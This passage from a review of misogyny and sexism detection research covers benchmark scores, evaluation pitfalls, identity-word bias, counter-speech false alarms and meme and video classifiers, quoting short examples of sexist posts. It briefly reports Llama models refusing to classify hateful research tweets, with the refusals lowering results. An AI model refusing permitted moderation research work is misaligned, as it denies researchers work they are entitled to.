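| Discredit | 287 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Damning | 67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stereotyping and objectification | 65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Threat of violence | 23 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Dominance | 22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Derailing | 11 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Sexual harassment | 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average of all eight | 787 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With focal loss, the average falls from 0.65 to 0.61 when the "none" class is left out, and to 0.57 when damning is left out as well. AMI has no damning category, and damning posts, which pray for harm, are probably easy to recognise because they tend to use similar words. The "none" and damning classes account for about half of the model's apparent lead over the best Italian score.

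Differences between the models may explain some of the rest. The best AMI categorisers of 2018 used counts of words or letters, while El Mahdaouy and colleagues fine-tuned MARBERT, an encoder pretrained on a billion Arabic tweets. The next-best ArMI team scored only 0.531 on categories. Using MARBERT wasn't enough to score well, since another team fine-tuned it with no extra steps and came last.

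Let-Mi is the strongest evidence against the idea that Arabic is easier. It is also in Arabic, has the same seven categories and counts "none" in the average, but the best categoriser Mulki and Ghanem trained on it scored 0.43. Scores therefore differ more between these two Arabic datasets, which share thousands of tweets, than they appear to between Arabic and Italian.

### When one tweet changes the ranking

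A category with very few test posts can decide a competition ranked by macro-F1. The Italian AMI test set has 512 misogynous tweets, of which two are derailing. A system that finds neither has an F1 of 0 for derailing. A slightly better version that finds one, with no false alarms, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

The average over the five categories rises by 0.67 ÷ 5, or about 0.13. AMI averages the category score with the target score, so the final score rises by about 0.067. The top two Italian teams were only 0.008 apart. If the tenth-place entry, which scored 0.446, had missed both derailing tweets, finding one would have raised its score to 0.513, above every other Italian entry.

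Small classes can also exaggerate the benefit of a training method. In the Arabic results above, focal loss raised the average by five points. About nine-tenths of that gain came from derailing and harassment, where the model correctly labelled three more tweets (two derailing and one harassment). Across all categories, the number of correct labels rose by only one, out of 787 tweets. Focal loss may well help with rare categories, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

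A confidence interval shows this kind of uncertainty. Passos and colleagues have 180 posts in their test set, so one post changes accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. They give a 95% interval for each main score and do not interpret differences that fall inside it. They use Wilson's formula, which works better with small samples than the usual plus-or-minus calculation. By this formula, a system that labelled 153 of 180 posts correctly would have an accuracy of 85%, with an interval from 79% to 89%. A recall of one derailing tweet out of two would have an interval from about 9% to 91%.

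The same formula gives the best Italian AMI detector an interval from 0.82 to 0.87, which includes the word-counting baseline's score of 0.83. The published accuracies alone therefore don't show that the winner was better than the baseline, though comparing the two systems' answers tweet by tweet would be a more sensitive test. In English, the winner beat the baseline by ten points, which is too large a gap to be explained by the choice of test tweets.

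### The effect of the base rate

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of posts that are misogynistic, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 10%, meaning that it flags 10% of harmless posts. Here is what it would do with 10,000 posts at three base rates:

| Misogynistic or sexist share | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
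|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, as in AMI's English test set | 3,910 | 540 | 88% | 0.86 | 88% |
| 24%, as in EDOS | 2,040 | 760 | 73% | 0.78 | 89% |
| 1%, closer to an ordinary stream of posts | 85 | 990 | 8% | 0.14 | 90% |

If 1% of 10,000 posts are misogynistic, there are 100 misogynistic posts and 9,900 harmless ones. The detector finds 85 of the 100 but also flags 990 of the 9,900, so its precision is 85 ÷ (85 + 990), or about 8%. Accuracy rises slightly even though precision falls sharply, because almost all the posts are now harmless and the detector still gets 90% of those right.

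With a base rate of 1% and the same recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. The real base rate may be lower. Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech in 0.19% of random English tweets, and at that rate the detector's precision would be below 2% if its current false-positive rate stayed the same.

These figures assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but they might not. Researchers often choose test posts that contain slurs or mention women, so the harmless posts in a test set may be harder to recognise as harmless than those in an ordinary stream. A detector's false-positive rate could then be lower in use than in the test, but it would have to be much lower to make up for the difference in base rate.

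False alarms affect categorisation too. If a cascade's categoriser had no "none" option, it would give every false alarm a category. At most 8% of the categories it gave to the 1,075 posts flagged at a 1% base rate could then be correct, however well it distinguished stereotyping from dominance. The EDOS category scores are a good measure of how well a system separates the categories, but they cover only sexist posts, so they don't reliably indicate how often a moderator would see the right category.

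### The Information Contrast Measure

The EXIST organisers point out that F1 penalises all mistakes between classes equally, even though calling a sexist post harmless is a more serious error than choosing the wrong type of sexism. They therefore rank systems by ICM, which Amigó and Delgado (2022), in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, adapted for categories arranged in levels and posts with several labels.

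ICM is based on information content (IC), which is higher for rarer labels:

IC(label) = −log₂(share of posts with that label)

A label that applies to half of all posts has an IC of 1. One that applies to a quarter has an IC of 2, and one that applies to an eighth has an IC of 3. If S is the set of labels the system gave a post and G is the set of correct labels, then:

ICM = 2 × IC(S) + 2 × IC(G) − 3 × IC(S and G combined)

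The combined information content (IC) of two labels is the sum of their ICs minus the IC of whatever they have in common. Stereotyping and objectification are both types of sexism, so the IC of "sexist" is subtracted from their sum. Stereotyping and "not sexist" have nothing in common, so their combined IC is the full sum.

Suppose half of all posts are sexist, a quarter show stereotyping and an eighth show objectification. The correct label for the map post is stereotyping, with an IC of 2. These are the scores for four possible answers:

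| System's answer | IC of the answer | IC combined with the correct label | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stereotyping and objectification | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Objectification | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Not sexist | 1 | 3 | −3 |

For objectification, the combined IC is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so ICM is 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 − 3 × 4 = −2. ICM penalises choosing the wrong type of sexism less than missing the sexism, and adding a wrong category to the right one cancels the credit for the right one. A correct answer in a rarer category would score more than 2.

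This ordering can fail for very rare categories. If fewer than one post in 16 showed objectification, wrongly choosing it for the map post would score below −3, worse than answering "not sexist". Tuning a system for ICM could therefore make it guess rare categories less often. Amigó and Delgado acknowledge a different limitation. When categories are unrelated, several correct labels on one item can earn as much as one correct label on each of several items, although they think the second should count for more.

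The highest possible ICM depends on how common each label is, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable. EXIST also reports a normalised score:

normalised ICM = (system's ICM + perfect ICM) ÷ (2 × perfect ICM)

A perfect system gets a normalised score of 1. A system that assigns no labels gets 0, as does any system that does worse. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, so a normalised score of 0.65 does not mean that 65% of the labels were right.

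ICM-Soft compares a system's probabilities with the annotators' vote shares. Plaza and colleagues calculate the IC of a category at a given level of agreement from the share of posts that reach at least that level. They estimate this share by fitting a normal curve to the votes. The combined IC uses the higher of the system's figure and the annotators' figure.

For example, consider only objectification, and suppose a third of annotators chose it for a post. If a quarter of all posts reach that level, the level's IC is 2. The system predicts five-sixths, which only one post in 16 reaches, so the prediction's IC is 4. The score is 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 − 3 × 4 = 0, while a prediction of one-third would have scored 2. Overconfidence therefore lowers the score even when some annotators chose the same category as the system.

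### EXIST 2025 on tweets

The 2026 edition of EXIST covered only memes and videos, so the most recent EXIST results on tweets are from 2025. Teams classified 2,076 test tweets in English and Spanish. The table shows normalised ICM for single answers and normalised ICM-Soft for vote shares.

| Task | Entries | Best | Average | Always "not sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, single answers | 158 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
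| Categories, single answers | 130 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Detection, vote shares | 65 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Categories, vote shares | 51 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Tian and colleagues had the best single answers on both tasks. The GrootWatch team led both vote-share rankings. It used a version of BERT that had a separate output for each task and received extra information about each tweet's context.

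On single answers, the best categoriser scored 19 points below the best detector. Part of that gap could come from the different baselines, since always answering "not sexist" scores 0.28 on detection but only 0.13 on categories. A fairer comparison is how far each system got from its baseline towards a perfect score. The best detector covered 78% of that distance and the best categoriser 60%, so the gap hardly changes.

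F1 shows a similar gap, though these scores aren't directly comparable either. Tian and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.82 for sexist tweets alone, while their categoriser's macro-F1 of 0.65 includes "not sexist" as a sixth class. Because of that class, a program that labels every tweet "not sexist" gets a category macro-F1 of 0.11 rather than zero.

ICM and macro-F1 can rank systems differently. In the category task, one entry with a macro-F1 of 0.32 ranked 74th by ICM, ahead of another with 0.48 that ranked 77th. The second may have added more wrong categories, which ICM penalises heavily, but the scores alone don't show whether it did. A platform that preferred extra labels to missing ones might reasonably choose the lower-ranked system.

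Predicting vote shares for the categories was much harder. The best entry's normalised score was below 0.5, which means its raw score was negative. About half of the entries did no better than a program that gave every tweet a 100% probability of being "not sexist".

### What a trustworthy report should state

A reader can interpret a score, and compare it with others, only if the report gives:

- which posts the categoriser received, and whether "none" counts towards its average
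- precision, recall and F1 for each category, with the number of test posts in each
- the base rate in the test set and the detector's false-positive rate, so that readers can work out precision for their own setting
- the scores of a simple baseline and of a program that always gives the most common answer, under the same rules
- a confidence interval for each main score, and the variation between repeated training runs
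- how the researchers turned annotators' votes into correct labels, and how many posts they left out because there was no majority

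## False alarms, missed posts and transfer to new settings

False alarms and missed posts often have different causes, and a detector's mistakes can change when it moves to a new platform or language.

### How "women" becomes a warning sign

A detector learns which words tend to appear in posts labelled misogynistic, and "women" is often one of them. Suppose that 1,000 training posts contain the word and 800 of those are misogynistic, compared with 45% of all the training posts. If a new post contains "women" and otherwise neutral words, a simple word-counting system will give it a probability of about 0.80 of being misogynistic, so it would flag "The women in my choir meet on Tuesdays". An encoder also uses context, but it learns from the same posts and can make the same mistake.

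In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) made the first attempt to measure this bias in misogyny detectors. They trained a small neural network on the English tweets from AMI 2018, and it reached 72% accuracy, two percentage points above the competition's winner.

They couldn't measure the bias on ordinary test tweets, because each word for women appears there in different contexts and with a different balance of labels. They therefore wrote their own sentences. They took synonyms for "woman" from a thesaurus, added the plurals and dropped any word that appeared fewer than three times in the tweets. They then put the remaining 12 terms into the same set of templates, such as these:

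| Harmless | Misogynous |
|---|---|
| appreciate [term] | hit [term] |
| amazing [term] | filthy [term] |
| [term] should be protected | [term] should be killed |

This produced 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous. An unbiased detector would make mistakes at the same rate whichever term a sentence contained.

Nozza and colleagues also used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen misogynous text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their detector had an AUC of 0.717 on real tweets and 0.634 on the templates. So in more than a third of template pairs, a harmless sentence like "appreciate women" scored higher than a misogynous one like "hit women".

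To correct this, they added harmless tweets containing the most affected terms until the share of misogynous tweets among those containing each term was about the same as in the dataset overall. In the invented example above, that would take about 780 harmless posts that mention women. The best version also balanced the tweets by length. For comparison, they tried adding the same number of randomly chosen tweets instead.

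| | No added tweets | Random tweets | Balanced tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in false-alarm rate between terms | 17.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Variation in miss rate between terms | 20.6 | 26.9 | 12.4 |
| AUC on templates | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.644 |
| AUC on real tweets | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.700 |

Balancing halved the variation in false alarms, and the false-alarm rate fell for every term. But the detector hardly improved at telling misogynous templates from harmless ones, and it missed more of the misogynous ones. Nozza and colleagues think this is because all the tweets they added for balance were harmless. Much of the improvement in false alarms may come from flagging fewer sentences.

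Another remedy is to edit sexist sentences just enough to make them no longer sexist, then train the system on both versions. If most of the edits just replace the words for women, the system can learn to rely even more on those words and may flag more harmless sentences that contain them. More varied edits reduce this problem.

### The fairness test in AMI 2020

Fersini and colleagues made this kind of test part of the 2020 AMI competition in Italian. They used 1,908 template sentences with words such as *moglie* (wife) and *fidanzata* (girlfriend), and calculated three versions of AUC for each word. For "wife", these compare:

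- misogynous and harmless sentences that both mention wives. A low AUC means the system can't tell them apart.
- misogynous sentences that don't mention wives and harmless ones that do. A low AUC means the word tends to cause false alarms.
- harmless sentences that don't mention wives and misogynous ones that do. A low AUC means the system tends to miss abuse of wives.

The final score combined these figures with AUC on real tweets. The printed formula adds the three measures without averaging them, so a perfect system would score 2 and one guessing at random would score 1. The organisers presumably did average them, since all the published scores are below 0.9.

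The word-counting baseline scored 0.602. The winner, a team from Google's Jigsaw, scored 0.882 after training its model further on Italian Wikipedia sentences that contained the identity words and were all labelled harmless. The team's other entry scored only 0.649, but Fersini and colleagues don't explain how the two entries differed. The second-place team, which combined an encoder with a list of misogynous words, scored 0.818.

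The winning score probably overstates how fair the system would be on real posts. The organisers gave the teams 2,014 template sentences to train on, so a system could do well by learning the templates.

The systems still made errors on unfamiliar words. About 39% of their answers were wrong for sentences about grandmothers, including the harmless "beautiful grandmothers", and about 48% were wrong for sentences with the verbs meaning "beat up" and "torture". Systems failed to flag a sentence saying that a female should be tortured. Many of the systems seem to have learned particular words more than the meaning of the sentences.

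On real tweets, most systems flagged an obscene insult to a male footballer whose username was the only clue to his gender. They also tended to flag tweets that contained aggressive words but had no clear target. In one, the writer worried that someone might misinterpret a hug and report it as sexual harassment or rape.

### Ambiguous words, counter-speech and personal insults

In *PejorativITy*, Muti (2024) studied 24 Italian words that have both an ordinary and an insulting meaning. *Balena* means whale, but people also use it for a fat woman. Other words on the list mean chicken, witch and toilet. An encoder that has mostly seen such a word as an insult will tend to flag its ordinary uses too.

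Muti collected 50 tweets for each word, 1,200 in total. Of the 581 that used one of these words as an insult, 190 (33%) were not misogynistic, mostly because the writer was reporting someone else's words or insulting a man. In one of these 190, the writer asks a woman how she can call herself a whale when she is beautiful.

Muti tried working out the meaning of ambiguous words first. One system replaced "whale" with "cetacean" if it classified the word as meaning the animal, and with "fat" if it classified it as an insult. A second system then checked the edited tweet for misogyny. This raised the macro-F1 of AlBERTo, an Italian encoder, from 0.68 to 0.77, although the test set had only 96 tweets. Some words have no good substitute. For example, the usual replacement for *acida* (sour, or peevish) doesn't work in a tweet about sour beer.

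The same idea made Llama 3 8B worse. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.60 when the prompt included the model's earlier judgement of the word. The model had often refused to make that judgement because the tweet was hateful, so the second step had less useful information.

The list also includes *femminista* (feminist) and *lesbica* (lesbian), which many women use to describe themselves. A system that treats these words as signs of abuse could flag those women's posts. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries about abuse of several groups and found related problems. The services often relied on identity words such as "black". They wrongly flagged counter-speech and slurs that a group had reclaimed, and they missed hate speech that used coded language. A platform using one of these services could therefore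 remove a group's replies to abuse while leaving some of that abuse up.

Counter-speech also causes false alarms in research systems. The ten best EDOS detectors all flagged a comment complaining that women have to entertain men to keep men from attacking them. Mulki and Ghanem found that their system sometimes mistook insults aimed at misogynists for misogyny. In one such tweet, the writer defends a journalist as more honest than her critics and calls the critics slaves of the corrupt.

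Whether flagging a woman's account of abuse counts as a false alarm depends on the dataset. EXIST labels such accounts sexist, so if a platform automatically removed every post flagged by a detector trained on EXIST, it would silence women who report harassment, even if the detector made no mistakes.

Both systems and annotators struggle to classify insults aimed at one woman. Kirk and colleagues found that the ten EDOS detectors wrongly flagged criticism of individual women's actions. One of their examples is a long complaint about a woman's choice of partner, but it ends with "Women can be dumb", so it is debatable whether the comment is only about her. Without the surrounding thread, readers often cannot tell whether a writer is criticising one woman or using her to attack women in general.

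### What the best EDOS systems missed

Most of the 162 mistakes shared by the ten best EDOS detectors were missed posts. Three-quarters of the missed posts were animosity or derogation, but those are also the two largest categories. The table compares the number of posts missed in each category with the number in the test set.

| Category | Sexist test posts | Missed by all ten | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
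| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% |
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% |

The systems missed prejudiced discussion most often, perhaps because it can read like ordinary argument. One example from the EDOS guidelines defends male leadership in boardrooms as necessary for efficiency. The systems also missed a slightly larger share of threats than of derogation, although Kirk and colleagues had expected threats to be easy to detect because they are usually explicit. The systems missed only nine threats, so that difference could be due to chance.

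Among the 100 posts that members of the EDOS team reread, 76 were real mistakes by the systems. These included 52 missed posts, and several patterns recurred:

- Apparent praise, such as a comment that STEM is easy enough for women to do.
- Stereotypes told as jokes. One writer has bought a smart car that won't start when his wife is in the driving seat.
- Irony, as in "either you worship women or you're a misogynist".
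- Slang and less common insults, such as "hag" and "witch".
- Questions. One post asks how a person learns to choke a woman, which is fairly explicit, but the systems still missed it.

Of the 24 labelling errors, 17 were sexist posts labelled as not sexist, and seven were non-sexist posts labelled as sexist. The writers of the 17 sexist posts often phrased a stereotype as speculation. One suggested that because women now have birth control, it makes sense that they would have more sex with the most desirable men.

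These corrections matter more for false alarms than for missed posts. Wrong labels accounted for 17 of the 41 apparent false alarms in the sample, but only seven of the 59 apparent misses. The best detectors may therefore wrongly flag fewer posts than their scores indicate.

### Implied misogyny and missing context

In *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) tested systems on implied misogyny. They used 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, mostly replies to news articles about women, and 2,409 English messages from existing datasets. All of them are misogynistic, so the score is recall.

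Existing encoders did badly. One detected 38% of the Italian comments and another detected 34% of the English ones. Llama 3 8B detected 74% in Italian and 72% in English when the prompt included a few examples. Refusals to answer are treated as misses in these figures. With another prompt, counting refusals as correct would have raised Llama's recall in English from 62% to 91%.

Prompting the model to work out the unstated assumption first didn't improve on its best results, and sometimes made its results worse. One Italian comment calls a woman an "anorexic liar". Llama's output stated that anorexia affects both men and women and labelled the comment as not misogynistic, although the Italian word has a feminine ending and the target is clearly a woman.

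When Muti and colleagues examined the assumptions that models wrote for 150 texts in each language, they found different kinds of error in Italian and English:

| Type of error | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference, with no more specific cause | 42 | 34 |
| Not recognising a person mentioned | 17 | 0 |
| Figurative language | 14 | 1 |
| Reversing the writer's meaning | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong translation or unfamiliar dialect | 10 | – |
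| Correct assumption but wrong label | 3 | 4 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 2 | 26 |

Irony was a much bigger problem in English because that dataset contains many jokes. Understanding the Italian comments more often requires knowing who someone is. In one, the writer says that "Pozzi" was better than another woman and didn't sing "but… the job was the same". The insult is clear only to a reader who knows that Moana Pozzi was a porn actress. Llama interpreted the comment as saying that Pozzi was the better singer.

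Showing a model the news headline above a comment can improve recall. *RAGing Against Misogyny* tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same Italian comments with and without the headline. Adding it raised recall from 0.77 to 0.89 with English instructions and from 0.84 to 0.87 with Italian instructions.

They also tried adding background information to the prompt from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or two books on misogyny and anti-feminism. Passages from the books gave the best recall on the Italian comments, 0.92, but they lowered recall on the English messages from 0.97 to 0.72. Many of the English messages contain slurs or simple jokes that need little background, so it isn't surprising that the books didn't help. The large drop suggests that loosely related passages interfered with the model's classification.

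None of these tests included harmless comments. A system that flagged everything would have a recall of 1, so it is unclear whether the headlines and books helped Llama tell harmful comments from harmless ones or just made it flag more comments of any kind. Testing it on harmless replies to the same articles would help settle this.

Llama's explanations suggest that its recall overstates its understanding. Two of the researchers rated explanations for 100 Italian comments from 0 to 2, where 1 meant partly right. The average was 0.59 without background information and 0.93 with passages from the books. *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in nine language models, which relied mostly on associations between words when asked to identify the social dynamics behind implicit misogyny.

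The Llama models in these studies are small. The much larger GPT-5.6 Terra missed few of the MuDAS comments that all three annotators called sexist, but wrongly flagged many others. Knowing more about the world may not be enough. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between language models and human annotators to the mainstream views of misogyny that the models reflect. A model could therefore understand a post and still disagree with the annotators about whether it was misogynistic.

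### Confusion between categories

The ten best EDOS categorisers most often confused animosity with derogation, and they often put prejudiced discussion in one of those two categories. They rarely confused threats with any other category, so threats seem fairly easy to categorise once a post is known to be sexist, even though detectors miss threats about as often as other sexist posts.

Mulki and Ghanem read the tweets that their best Let-Mi categoriser got wrong and found five main causes:

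- Too few training examples. This mostly affected derailing, dominance and sexual harassment.
- Tweets that fit two categories. One asks a woman whether she is really a journalist and tells her to stay at home and cook. Annotators labelled it stereotyping, but it also discredits her work.
- Sarcasm.
- Curses that the writer had invented.
- Tweets that are not misogynistic, including general insults and attacks on misogynists.

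More labelled tweets would help with the first of these problems and probably with sarcasm. They would do little for tweets that fit two categories, so Mulki and Ghanem planned a multi-label version of the dataset. The last problem is one of detection.

They don't say how many mistakes each cause accounts for, so their analysis can't show how much of the gap between detection and categorisation comes from the categories themselves. Their results do suggest that rare categories account for a large part of the gap. Averaged over the eight labels, the best system's precision was 0.62 and its recall only 0.38. It mostly missed posts that belonged under the rarer labels, as a system trained on too few examples would tend to do.

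### From general hate speech to misogyny

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* tests whether a hate speech detector can also find misogyny. Two encoders were trained on 800 comments, a mix of harmless ones and ones that moderators had removed from Wykop, a Polish social network. They then classified Facebook comments for misogyny. The study also includes two encoders already safety-trained on broader collections of harmful text.

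| Encoder and training | Macro-F1 on general harmful language | Macro-F1 on misogyny |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, general harmful language | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| BERT, misogyny | – | 0.753 |
| HerBERT, general harmful language | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| HerBERT, misogyny | – | 0.760 |
| HerBERT-Guard, safety training | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| Bielik-Guard, safety training | 0.875 | 0.632 |

BERT's score fell by 31 points on the misogyny test. Part of the drop came from the test being harder, since BERT still scored 12 points lower there after training on misogyny itself. BERT lost the other 19 points because it had trained on a different kind of comment. HerBERT lost about 25 points for the same reason.

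The two encoders also failed in opposite ways. Judging from the published scores, BERT missed about 58% of the misogynistic comments and wrongly flagged 27% of the neutral ones, while HerBERT missed about 28% and wrongly flagged around 66%. A team moving a detector to a new setting therefore can't assume whether it will become too strict or too lenient.

Safety training seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. Bielik-Guard lost 24 points, while HerBERT-Guard lost only six, partly because its score on general harmful language started lower. Both still did better on misogyny than the encoders trained only on general harmful language.

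The small test set alone doesn't explain the drop. Wilson confidence intervals for BERT's accuracy, based on the 174 test comments, are 51% to 65% with general training and 68% to 81% with training on misogyny, so they don't overlap. The reason is harder to establish, because the platform and the topic changed along with the type of abuse. All 867 comments in the misogyny dataset come from Facebook discussions of one controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. An encoder trained on some of them could learn how people talk about her as well as how they express misogyny.

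The labels are another limitation, because GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 assigned them and an expert decided only the cases where the two disagreed. Any mistake that both models made stayed in the data. Such mistakes may not have been rare, since the expert agreed only moderately with each model. An encoder trained on this dataset may therefore owe some of its score to learning the two models' labelling patterns. One example of stereotyping is a saying about a country woman and a barn, which seems at least as much about class as gender.

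When BERT was used to separate stereotyping from misogyny, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.753 to 0.747, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.573. The whole dataset has only 44 stereotyping comments, so the test set probably had about nine. HerBERT-Guard's F1 for stereotyping was 0.67, compared with 0.20 for BERT, but that difference depends on a few comments.

Tian and colleagues cite earlier research that also found a drop in performance when models trained on general offensive language were used to detect sexism. The Polish results suggest that a modest amount of local data can recover much of the loss. Fewer than 700 labelled comments raised BERT's score by 19 points, although the improvement might be smaller on comments about a different controversy.

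### Moving between languages

Lexicons built for one language can't always be fully translated into another. When Mulki and Ghanem translated the lexicons from Frenda's English and Spanish system into Arabic, they had to leave out the one for abbreviations because it couldn't be translated. The adapted system did slightly better than word counts on Let-Mi, but this may be due more to its use of letter sequences than to the translated words.

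An encoder trained on several languages avoids word-by-word translation, but there is only weak evidence that it improves results. In the main task of AMI 2020, which covered misogyny and aggressiveness, Jigsaw's multilingual approach came first with a score of 0.741. The best official entry that used only the organisers' Italian data scored 0.734, and a late entry with the same restriction scored 0.744.

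The instructions in a prompt can be in the same language as the post or a different one, and neither choice is always better. On the Italian comments in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Italian instructions gave higher recall when the prompt included only the comment, but English instructions did better when it also included the headline. Researchers therefore need to test the prompt's language and contents together, using posts from the community where they plan to use the system.

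## Memes and videos

A meme might pair a photo of a woman puzzling over an upside-down map with the caption "Meet our new navigator". The photo and caption are each harmless alone, but together they repeat the stereotype in the map post, that women can't read maps. The same caption over a photo of a ship's officer at work would be harmless, so a detector has to analyse the image and text together.

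*Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent, 2026) cites the Hateful Memes Challenge, which Facebook ran in 2020, as an early demonstration of how hard it is to detect hateful memes. Leading multimodal models (models that process more than one kind of input) did little better than chance on memes whose text and picture were inoffensive separately but offensive together.

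### How systems combine words, pictures and sound

Most systems first turn as much of a meme or video as possible into text. Optical character recognition reads the caption in an image, and speech recognition software such as Whisper transcribes what people say in a video. But the four words of the navigator meme's caption are harmless on their own, so a text classifier that received only the caption would have nothing to flag.

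Some systems therefore have another model write a description of the picture and add it to the caption. This works only if the description includes the detail that the meme's point depends on. For example, "a woman with a map" would leave out the point of the navigator meme.

Researchers can also train separate classifiers for text and pictures and combine their outputs. If each gives the navigator meme a 0.10 probability of being sexist, any weighted average of the two is also 0.10, so the system won't flag it. Plaza and colleagues describe how one EXIST 2025 team tried a different rule, which flags a video if any one of the text, sound and picture classifiers flags it. This rule catches a sexist voice-over on harmless footage, but it would still miss the navigator meme.

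To recognise a harmful combination of caption and picture, a system has to combine the two before it classifies the meme. Separate encoders can turn the caption and the picture into lists of numbers, and a classifier then learns from both lists together. Alternatively, a large multimodal model can take the whole meme with a prompt. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026) also compares each meme with related ones, since memes often reuse the same jokes.

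Adding a meme's image to its text doesn't always improve detection. On the EXIST memes, Arcos and colleagues found that a text encoder alone had an AUC of 0.704, and combining it with an image encoder gave 0.699. Adding a written description from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small multimodal model, raised the AUC to 0.768. However, the description included a preliminary analysis of whether the meme was sexist, so some of the gain may come from that analysis rather than from the details of the image.

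Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) got nearly the opposite result on the same memes. Numbers from an image encoder clearly improved their system, while removing the written descriptions made almost no difference. They generated the descriptions with BLIP, an older captioning model, and suggest that such captions leave out gender roles and sexualised details.

They also had a small language model answer yes-or-no questions about each meme, such as whether it objectified women. Adding these answers gave their best score in development but barely helped on the official test, where the score on vote shares was 0.426 with them and 0.424 without. When scored on single answers, the version without the model's answers did slightly better.

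### MAMI, the 2022 meme competition

In *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022) describe MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification), a competition with 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes in English. They collected memes from Twitter, Reddit and meme sites, partly by searching anti-feminist forums and discussions of famous women. Half the memes in each set are misogynous. Three crowd workers labelled each meme, and the majority vote determined its label.

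The second task had four types, and a meme could have several:

| Type | What it covers | Share of misogynous training memes | Share of misogynous test memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming | Insults about women's bodies, or about behaviour that breaks expectations of women | 25% | 29% |
| Stereotype | Fixed ideas about women's roles or personalities | 56% | 70% |
| Objectification | Treating a woman as an object | 44% | 70% |
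| Violence | Showing or calling for violence against women | 19% | 31% |

In one training meme, the speaker orders a woman to make a sandwich and warns her not to wait to be asked twice. The meme has three of the four labels: stereotype, objectification and violence. The shares in the table imply that misogynous memes averaged about 1.4 labels in the training set but 2.0 in the test set. Systems were therefore tested on a different mix of categories from the one they were trained on, as in the English AMI data.

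Fersini and colleagues reported annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.58 on whether a meme was misogynous and 0.34 on which types of misogyny it contained. The second figure is low even though it comes from a version of kappa that gives partial credit when two annotators' sets of labels overlap.

The best detector had a macro-F1 of 0.834, and three teams tied for the best categorisation score, a weighted F1 of 0.731. The two scores aren't directly comparable because weighted F1, unlike macro-F1, counts common types more heavily. The median entry scored 0.68 on both tasks. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

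False alarms were much more common than missed memes. Of the 500 harmless test memes, 220 were wrongly flagged by at least 33 of the 65 teams, while only 46 of the 500 misogynous memes were missed by that many. Among the 109 harmless memes that at least three-quarters of the teams flagged, 38% contained words or phrases such as "woman", "kitchen" or "make me a sandwich", and 31% showed women in close-up. Text detectors often treat the word "women" as a sign of misogyny, and these systems seem to have learned to do the same with pictures of women.

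The misogynous memes that were hardest to classify depended on the combination of text and image. One pairs neutral text with a picture of an ordinary object whose shape gives the text a sexual meaning. Only six teams classified it correctly.

In the mistakes that most teams shared, systems tended to miss shaming and violence, the two rarer of the four types, and to flag stereotypes and objectification where the annotators had not.

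### FineMuSe and Spanish videos

*Beyond Binary Classification*, published in February 2026, introduces FineMuSe, a dataset of 828 short videos in Spanish. It builds on MuSeD, a 2025 dataset of 367 TikTok videos and 33 from BitChute, a site with little moderation. MuSeD had only yes-or-no labels. FineMuSe adds 428 YouTube Shorts and labels all the videos on three levels:

- Sexist or not.
- For sexist videos, one or more of four types: stereotypes; denial of inequality or rejection of feminism; discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity; and objectification. For other videos, counter-speech, a report of a sexist experience, or neither.
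- Irony and humour, in both sexist and non-sexist videos.

Because of the third type, FineMuSe covers more than misogyny. Researchers can use its labels for harmless videos to check whether a system mistakes a woman's account of abuse for abuse itself, but the published experiments on types cover only the sexist types.

Two teams of three experts labelled half the videos each. Agreement between the experts (kappa) on the yes-or-no label for full videos was between 0.67 and 0.85. For the four types of sexism, it ranged from 0.73 for discrimination to −0.01 for objectification, depending on the team and the set of videos.

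The models received prompts without examples. Some had only the text, including a transcript of the speech, and others also had two to ten still frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also tested on the video itself. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for TikTok and BitChute and the second is for YouTube.

| Model and input | Sexist or not, accuracy (%) | Four types, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
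| Random answers | 50.0 / 50.0 | 31.7 / 35.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, text | 83.3 / 75.1 | 39.8 / 41.1 |
| GPT-4o, text | 78.0 / 76.9 | 62.1 / 63.2 |
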